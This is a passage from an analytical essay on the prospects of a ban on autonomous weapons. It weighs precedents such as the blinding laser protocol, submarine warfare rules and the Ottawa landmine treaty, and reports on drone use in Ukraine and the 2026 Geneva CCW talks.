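Human Rights Watch suggests that stigma may help to explain why no state, even outside the protocol, has produced or used blinding lasers. No state is known to have used them in war, but the claim that none has produced them is harder to reconcile with the ZM-87, which Norinco was already advertising. It is also uncertain how much of this restraint is due to the protocol, since the United States cancelled its main programme eight days before the parties adopted the text. The negotiations may have prompted that decision, but campaigners had also publicised ten American laser programmes in May.

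The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof answered the memorandum in the same month in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof, 2015). She combined her own study of past bans with a similar one by Sean Watts and listed twelve circumstances that favour a ban. She thought many of them had helped the laser protocol, but only one, an active public campaign, would help a ban on autonomous weapons. Her other distinctions between the two cases vary in strength.

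Two of them concern usefulness. A ban is more likely to work if the weapon is ineffective, or if armies have another way to do the same job. American military studies had called blinding lasers "highly effective force multipliers", but an army without them can still dazzle an enemy temporarily, or shoot him. The usual substitute for an autonomous drone is a piloted one, which is adequate until an enemy jams its radio. Defences against incoming missiles have no human substitute, though a ban on weapons that target people need not cover them. Crootof is largely right about usefulness, because jamming is likely to be worst where armies most want drones.

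She also thinks a ban is easier if the weapon is familiar, if states have regulated something like it before and if armies do not yet depend on it. Blinding lasers were new too, but governments knew fairly precisely what they were giving up. Her claim that autonomous weapons have no history of related regulation goes too far, because landmines also kill without anyone choosing the victim, and states have regulated them since 1980. Her point about dependence is much stronger, because blinding lasers had hardly left the prototype stage in 1995, while some autonomous weapons were already in service when she wrote.

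Crootof also thinks a ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon causes needless suffering or cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. Revulsion at blindness helped the protocol banning blinding lasers, but a drone's explosive wounds people much as any other explosive does. She thinks armies can use autonomous weapons discriminately, while Human Rights Watch doubts it. Their disagreement may not matter much for this comparison, because the ban on blinding lasers has held even though a laser can be aimed at a single soldier.

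Crootof expects states to resist a ban on a weapon that would upset the military balance. Human Rights Watch concedes that autonomous weapons might transform warfare, as lasers would not have, but concludes that this makes a ban more urgent. That urgency does not make governments more willing to accept a ban. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a survey of attempts to restrict weapons since antiquity, note that popes banned the crossbow in 1097 and 1139, probably because it let a barely trained commoner kill a knight. Rulers disliked the crossbow for the same reason but still hired crossbowmen, and by the end of the twelfth century it was in widespread use. This suggests that Russell's appeal to the self-interest of strong states may fail, since they might agree that cheap drones threaten them and still buy drones because their rivals do.

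Her remaining conditions are that states are committed, that the ban is clear and narrow, and that others can identify violations. Commitment can change quickly, as the US government's did in 1995. Clarity depends partly on the drafters, who could choose a narrower target than all autonomous weapons. Violations of the laser protocol are not much easier to identify than violations of an autonomous weapons ban would be. Peters notes that rangefinders can be modified into weapons against the eye, and nobody inspects them. The ban has probably survived this weakness because a state would gain so little by cheating.

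The protocol therefore shows only that a pre-emptive ban can last for a weapon that armies could easily replace. Crootof hoped that governments would regulate what they would not prohibit, through a framework treaty with separate protocols on matters such as accountability and proliferation. She also wrote that autonomous weapons were far more like submarines, which states had tried to regulate, than like blinding lasers.

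### Submarines

Russia proposed a ban on submarines at the Hague peace conference of 1899. Delegates were divided, with many thinking submarines would only ever defend coasts, and the proposal failed. The older law of naval war still applied. A warship could sink an enemy warship without warning, but it had to stop and search a merchant ship first, and see the crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine can hardly do this, because it is very vulnerable on the surface and has no room for another ship's crew.

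German submarines mostly kept to the rules in the first months of the First World War. Then Britain declared the whole North Sea a military area, and Germany replied by declaring a war zone around the British Isles in which it would sink merchant ships without warning. Britain had armed some of its merchant ships and told their captains to treat any approaching submarine as hostile, so a German commander who surfaced to give a warning risked his boat. In May 1915 a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* and killed more than 1,000 people, 128 of them American. After American protests, Germany showed some restraint, on and off, until January 1917, when it abandoned restraint in the hope of breaking the stalemate. The United States entered the war in April.

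Britain proposed abolishing submarines at the Washington conference of 1921–22, but France and others refused. The naval powers instead restated the old rules in a 1922 treaty that never took effect, the London Naval Treaty of 1930 and the London Protocol of 1936. Under the protocol, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship without first putting the passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety, unless the ship resisted or persistently refused to stop. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather was suitable and land or another vessel was close. Britain, the United States and Japan signed, and Germany joined later that year.

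Submarines were still just as fragile. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, Hitler ordered his submarines to follow the rules. But Britain armed its merchant ships again, and even an unarmed ship could now report a submarine's position by radio. Within weeks Germany was allowing attacks without warning on several kinds of merchant ship, and in time all sides gave up the rules. The United States, which had protested loudly in 1915, did not try to keep them. Hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the navy ordered its fleet to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare".

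Hardly anyone was punished for breaking the protocol. The Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had violated it but did not base his sentence on those breaches. One reason was a statement from Admiral Chester Nimitz that American submarines in the Pacific had fought without restrictions from the day the United States entered the war.

The submarine case supports the objection better than any other. The rules required a submarine to give up its concealment, the one thing that made it valuable. A rule that a person must approve every attack could likewise take away what makes an autonomous drone valuable, its ability to operate without a radio link. In both cases, the pressure to abandon the rule comes from an enemy's ordinary countermeasures, which were armed freighters for submarines and are jamming for drones. Restraint can therefore collapse even if neither side planned to cheat.

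Scharre and Lamberth find instead that outright bans tend to last longer than rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances, because militaries at war keep expanding the permitted uses. They think a complete ban on submarines might have worked better. They may be right, but Britain proposed one and could not get other states to agree. Their finding also complicates Crootof's argument, since regulation may be easier to agree on than prohibition but harder to maintain.

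The 1899 conference did ban one new way of fighting. The powers agreed not to drop projectiles or explosives from balloons for five years, at a time when nobody knew what aircraft would be able to do. A second conference renewed the declaration in 1907, but Germany and France did not sign. In the first weeks of the war in 1914, a German airship bombed Liège in Belgium and killed nine civilians. The five-year ban had gained some time, but the main military powers abandoned it once aircraft began to look useful.

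### Landmines

A CCW protocol of 1980 allowed anti-personnel mines but required armies to keep them away from civilians, for instance by marking minefields. Many armies ignored it. When the parties reviewed the protocol in 1995, only fourteen states supported a ban, and the consensus rule made one impossible. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in fourteen months and sign a ban without the objectors. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts how 122 countries signed it in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China have never joined.

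Members of the Ottawa treaty may not use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines under any circumstances. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields. The treaty still allows mines that only a vehicle sets off. The drafters put this concession in the definitions, where it would not obscure the simple message of a total ban.

The treaty's clearest effect is on stockpiles. According to Global Rift, 94 countries have together destroyed more than 55 million mines. Open trade in mines also nearly stopped, even among states outside the treaty, although in late 2024 the United States agreed to supply them to Ukraine. The United States had pledged in 2014 not to use mines outside the Korean peninsula, but the first Trump administration dropped that pledge in 2020.

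Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from roughly 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013, partly because of clearance work and the end of several wars. They have since risen, to 6,279 in 2024 (UN News, *Landmine casualties hit four-year high as treaty setbacks deepen*, 2025) and at least 6,929 in 2025 (Human Rights Watch, *Landmines*, 2026). ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the latest rise mainly to Myanmar, which is outside the treaty, and to Syria. These figures show how little a treaty protects people whose government or enemies have not accepted it, but they do not suggest that members have gone back to laying mines.

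In the spring of 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland announced that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty, citing a growing military threat from Russia (The Star, *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high*, 2025). Russia has mined Ukraine heavily, so the five had been giving up a defensive weapon without any matching restraint from the neighbour they feared. Poland's withdrawal, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February 2026, and 162 members remain.

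Ukraine could not leave the treaty as they did, because a member that is at war when its notice period ends stays bound until the war is over. Ukraine says instead that it has suspended the treaty. Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaigners' annual survey, calls the suspension unlawful, and Canada and the UN also reject it.

The withdrawals support the objection because they are evidence that states keep a ban as long as it puts them at little disadvantage. All five had belonged to the treaty for more than a decade, and they left when an invasion began to seem possible. But they gave six months' notice rather than cheating in secret, and most of the other members, which do not border Russia, have stayed. The same five governments would probably be the first to leave a ban on autonomous weapons that Russia refused to join, if they signed it at all.

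The 2008 convention on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs that often fail to explode on impact and can go off later when a civilian picks one up, has had a similar history with fewer members. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave it, again because of Russia. Yusupov (2026), in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, reports new threats of procurement and proliferation.

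### Conditions for success

Scharre and Lamberth conclude that a restriction succeeds when states want it and can make it work. They want it if the weapon seems more horrible than useful. They can make it work if it is clear what is prohibited, armies can respect the limit in battle, rivals can see who complies, and few states have to agree. Legal form matters little in their view, since states have broken binding treaties and kept informal understandings. Armies at war hold back mostly because they fear the enemy will reply in kind.

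The table applies these conditions to the three cases. The judgements are rough.

| Condition | Blinding lasers | Submarine rules | Landmine ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armies can do without what the rule forbids | Yes | No | Yes, until a strong neighbour threatens |
| People find it horrible | Yes | Yes, when civilians drown | Yes |
| The line is clear | Yes | Only on paper | Yes, apart from the definitions |
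| Armies can respect it in battle | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
| Rivals can see a breach | Partly | Yes | Mostly |
| Few states have to agree | No | Yes | No |
| Outcome | Held so far | Collapsed in war | Held for most members |

Opponents of a ban often stress that a weapons rule is more likely to hold when few states have to agree to it and violations are hard to hide. The submarine rules did well on both conditions, because a handful of naval powers could have settled the matter and nobody can hide a sunken liner for long. Blinding lasers did badly on both, since by the mid-1990s some thirty countries had military lasers of some kind. Yet the laser ban held and the submarine rules collapsed. In these cases, what states had to give up to keep the rule mattered more than whether violations could be detected or how many states had to agree. This weakens the claim that a ban must fail if nobody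 can detect cheating, though it supports the claim that states will not give up a real advantage.

Scharre and Lamberth drew their conditions from much the same history, so the fact that the conditions fit it is weak evidence for them. The landmine withdrawals are a fairer test because they came later. In 2022 the two had pointed out that Finland and Ukraine hinted in 2014 that they might leave the landmine treaty, and that many countries might have given up mines after the Cold War only because they were not using them. A weapon's value to an army evidently depends on the country's neighbours and on what else the army has.

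They also deny that only useless weapons can be banned. Gas has some military use, since it forces an enemy to fight in masks, yet most armies have refrained from using it. The three cases in this section fit the narrower claim that a ban on a useful weapon can last if armies have a tolerable substitute.

For new weapons, Scharre and Lamberth advise drafters to define a banned weapon by its purpose, as the laser protocol does, because technical details date quickly. With autonomous weapons, a definition based on purpose makes compliance harder to check, since a government could change the software after inspectors left. They also suggest prohibiting all small armed drones, whatever software they run. Inspectors could check that rule by sight, but armies would also have to give up piloted drones, their best substitute for autonomous ones.

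## Autonomous weapons in use and the Geneva talks of 2026

How much armies would lose under a ban on autonomous weapons depends partly on what they already use. A pilot steers a remotely piloted drone by video until it hits. With a semi-autonomous drone, the pilot chooses the target and software finishes the attack. An autonomous drone chooses the target itself. The same airframe can serve as any of the three, so battlefield reports often don't distinguish between them.

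### What armies already use

Campaigners often cite Libya in 2020. A UN panel of experts reported the next year that combat drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a Turkish multicopter, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. It added that the autonomous weapons could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". Russell, in Issues in Science and Technology, writes that Kargus hunted the troops autonomously, which goes further than the panel did. The panel did not say that a Kargu had killed anyone it had picked out itself, and the manufacturer's chief executive said that an operator must press a button before it attacks. The Libyan case is good evidence that such a weapon had reached a battlefield by 2020, but only weak evidence that it chose its own victims.

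The evidence from Ukraine is better, and most of it concerns semi-autonomous drones. A drone is most likely to lose its radio link in the last few hundred metres, as it descends towards a target protected by a jammer. If the pilot has already marked the target, software can track it and steer the drone the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs nearly seven drones for each hit without the software and fewer than two with it. In July 2025 the software company Auterion announced it would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits. After Ukraine's raid on Russian bomber bases that June, its security service said some drones had lost their signal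 and used AI to complete the mission along a planned route.

There is less evidence of drones that choose their own targets. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, which it said could search for and select targets using AI. Ukraine is not a neutral source, and wreckage is better evidence of a drone's capabilities than of how it was used. In November 2026, NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) still described the drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza as semi-autonomous, with humans very remotely in control. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) calls autonomous weapons "already a reality". Both may be right, since the ICRC's definition is broad enough to include some missile defences.

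The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). We can't tell from the name how much its weapons decide for themselves. But a command brings budgets and careers that officers will defend, so Crootof's condition that armies should not yet depend on the weapon is getting harder to meet.

### Why software is hard to inspect

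A software update can make a semi-autonomous drone autonomous, so inspectors would have to read the code, confirm that the drones run it and check again after every update. No army would readily agree to that, because the code reveals what the drone looks for and what confuses it, which would help an enemy build decoys.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman gave a general account of this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Rivals could usually save money by all arming less, yet they seldom agree to do so. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because inspections must reveal enough to show that a state is not cheating, but not so much that its rival could use the information to attack. If the rival needs to see more than the state can safely show, they will not reach an agreement, even if both want one. In Iraq after 1991, one of their examples, inspections thorough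 enough to convince Washington that Saddam Hussein had no hidden weapons could also have helped it to attack him.

This trade-off is unusually bad for autonomous weapons because nobody can learn what a drone's software does without learning a good deal about the weapon. By comparison, a satellite can count missile silos without revealing how the missiles work.

The definition that government experts agreed in Geneva on 4 September 2026 does not make inspection easier. It covers a "combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. The legal scholar Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that in a military network one sensor may find a target, another machine may confirm it and a weapon elsewhere may fire. The combination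 can change with circumstances, so it is not always possible to tell in advance which equipment makes up the autonomous weapon.

The experts also excluded from the definition attacks in which a person chooses the specific target and the timing, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. Most of the drones documented in Ukraine would therefore fall outside the definition. Armies could more easily accept a ban that uses this definition, since they would keep the software that defeats jamming. But inspectors would have to distinguish a drone programmed to hit one particular truck from one programmed to find trucks, and the two may look identical.

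### Records, factories and a size limit

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, physicists who support a ban, proposed in 2013 that armies keep records of human control instead of disclosing their weapons' software. For each attack, the army would store what the operator saw and ordered. It would then compute a short code, or fingerprint, from the file and deposit only the fingerprint with an international body. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the attack. If somebody later alleges a breach, the army must produce a file that matches the fingerprint, which an altered file would not do.

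This would put the burden of proof on the accused state. However, a jammed drone cannot send back a record of its last minutes, and a state can deny that the drone was its own. The records would also show little about how much thought went into a decision, because an operator who approves a hundred targets in a minute would still leave a complete set.

Policing mass production looks harder than it did when Scharre suggested that a million armed mini-drones would have to be autonomous because there would be too few people to fly them. Ukraine made more than two million drones in 2024, by its government's count, and pilots flew most of the armed ones, one at a time. High output is therefore no longer a sign of autonomy, and inspectors would have to look for a huge stockpile that someone could launch all at once.

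Another approach is to ban a physical class of weapon. Russell compares the size limit his group discussed in 2019 with the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. After an engineer in Russia invented a bullet that exploded inside its victim, Russian diplomats feared an arms race and called a conference, which banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. The limit separated rifle bullets from artillery shells, so armies kept their artillery and lost only a bullet that few wanted.

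Russell writes that this ban holds "at least approximately" today. States have largely kept to its purpose, and the rule against bullets designed to explode inside a person has survived. But states ignored the 400-gram limit where it ruled out something useful. Aircraft fired explosive and incendiary bullets at each other in the First World War, and armies now use many grenades and small cannon shells that weigh far less than 400 grams.

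A weight threshold for banning armed drones would work best if it were very low. A treaty could, for example, ban every armed drone, piloted or not, whose munition weighs less than 100 grams. Inspectors would not need to read any code, and armies would lose little, because the grenades that pilots drop in Ukraine typically weigh several times as much. The ban would cover the tiny drone that Russell imagines, which carries three grams of explosive, but not the Kargu-2, which carries about 1.4 kilograms.

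Even so, the rule would make mass attacks harder. A forty-foot shipping container holds about 67 cubic metres, enough for a million drones of 67 cubic centimetres each. If a packed Kargu-2 takes up 20 litres, the same container holds about 3,300 of them, which could still carry out a terrible attack, but a much smaller one. A limit high enough to cover the Kargu-2 would also cover many of the piloted drones at the front. Armies would insist on an exemption for those, and inspectors would again have to read code to tell which drones were exempt.

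Russell considers a size limit "better than nothing", but he fears pressure from manufacturers and a black market. He also fears that a limit would mean accepting that machines may decide whom to kill, whereas a total ban would preserve the stigma against this. The history of the 400-gram limit supports his concern about pressure. It is more encouraging about stigma, since exploding bullets remained disreputable even though explosive shells were legal.

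### The draft text

In 2023 the parties to the CCW asked the expert group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be legally binding. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, revised a "rolling text" as the talks went on. Its basic plan was to prohibit systems that nobody could use lawfully and to regulate the rest. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), included the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so any delegation could still reopen any line.

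By 4 September 2026, 76 states, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, had backed negotiations on the basis of the text. The count comes from *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the research arm of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. But these states had endorsed versions drafted between May 2025 and the start of the last session, on 31 August. The experts changed the text that week, so the figure does not measure support for the final version.

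The final version asks states to operate the weapons under responsible human command, to limit their targets, duration and area, and to be able to switch them off where feasible. It also rules out shifting responsibility to a machine. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC objected that the experts had restated general principles of humanitarian law without agreeing on any prohibitions. A ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably had wide support, but the text omits it. Sari still calls the report a "significant diplomatic breakthrough". That seems fair for the definition, which Russia and the United States also accepted, but governments postponed the dispute over what to forbid.

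### The Review Conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with several rival proposals. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a protocol drafted within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, had suggested two years (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). The United States proposed a five-year mandate for voluntary guidelines. It argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that governments could update guidelines as technology changed and apply them without waiting for ratification.

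| | Instrument | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | Voluntary guidelines | First version by end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Decision adopted | Legal status undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so the delegates carried on informally behind closed doors. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written by a supporter of a treaty, describes the talks that followed. A clear majority backed Schialer's plan early in the week, but by Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, which nobody seemed able to explain,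 and it shrank overnight to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had gone. Negotiators announced the deal an hour later.

Under the official decision, which the UN will issue as document CCW/CONF.VII/11, the expert group must "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" that sets out how humanitarian law applies to these weapons and how to implement that law. The group will also consider whether the law needs further development. The group meets on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and reports to the parties in 2028. Stanciuc, citing Politico, writes that the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument.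 日本時事新聞, working from the adopted text, reports that the experts must recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol. Since the group makes its recommendations by consensus, Russia or the United States can block that recommendation too.

According to Stop Killer Robots, the previous Review Conference, in 2021, had also told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus", but only "possible measures". Since then the task has moved from measures to elements and now to an instrument. That is some progress in five years, but the reluctant powers have not had to accept an obligation at any stage.

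### How much the consensus rule explains

On 29 October, 163 states voted in the General Assembly's disarmament committee to urge the CCW's parties to begin negotiations. Only the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and nine states, including China, abstained. The conference would probably have started work on a protocol if it had decided by majority vote.

However, the parties adopted the blinding laser protocol by consensus in 1995, after the United States changed its position, so the consensus rule does not prevent every ban. Russia and the United States were also not the only governments reluctant to accept binding rules. According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had resisted them too. France wanted a "hybrid document" and Germany an "international instrument" instead of a protocol. If these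 governments had lost a vote, they could have stayed out, since a protocol binds only the states that accept it.

The deadlock therefore supports the claim that leading powers will not sign, at least for now, but it is poor evidence that a ban would fail among the states that do sign. If anything, Russia's conduct suggests that a treaty would put it at some disadvantage. Russia fought over the word "negotiate" until 3:30 a.m., and it would have had less reason to do so if it expected to ignore the rules without penalty.

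### Routes outside the CCW

Russell predicted in 2022 that the diplomacy would move to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. The Assembly's resolutions do not create a ban, but it can call a conference to negotiate a treaty, or adopt a finished text and open it for signature. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and the Assembly adopted it by vote within days. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons have only the September elements so far, not a finished treaty that the Assembly could adopt.

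Russell's example is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the Assembly adopted in 1996 after talks elsewhere had stalled. It has never taken effect, because 44 named states must ratify it and several, including the United States and China, have not. Yet in the 25 years after its adoption, only India, Pakistan and North Korea tested nuclear weapons. The major powers had already been giving up tests, so the treaty was not solely responsible. Drafters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could avoid the ratification problem by requiring a modest number of ratifications from any states, rather than from named ones.

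Willing governments could also negotiate outside the UN, as they did for the Ottawa treaty on landmines. Without the objectors, they could agree on clear prohibitions, but the main producers would probably stay away. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), a draft resolution, had 21 sponsors, none of them a leading maker of military drones. 日本時事新聞 argues that a treaty without the major powers would bind Japan and leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated. The withdrawals from the landmine treaty suggest that governments with dangerous neighbours will take this argument seriously.

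Such a treaty could still be useful to other states. Members could refuse to buy the weapons or to let them pass through their territory, and could make it a crime for companies and armed groups to build them. Exporters would lose customers, and some manufacturers might stop making the weapons. In 2016 Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, announced that it would stop producing them, although the United States had never joined the ban. The company blamed falling orders and the political climate. But the American government kept its stocks and sent cluster shells to Ukraine in 2023.

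A treaty of this kind would probably have the least effect on the United States and China, where the pressure for autonomy is greatest, because it would give them no new reason to trust each other. Its supporters could draft prohibitions elsewhere while remaining in the Geneva talks, where they could use the expert group to press the major powers for the voluntary guidelines that the United States has already offered.
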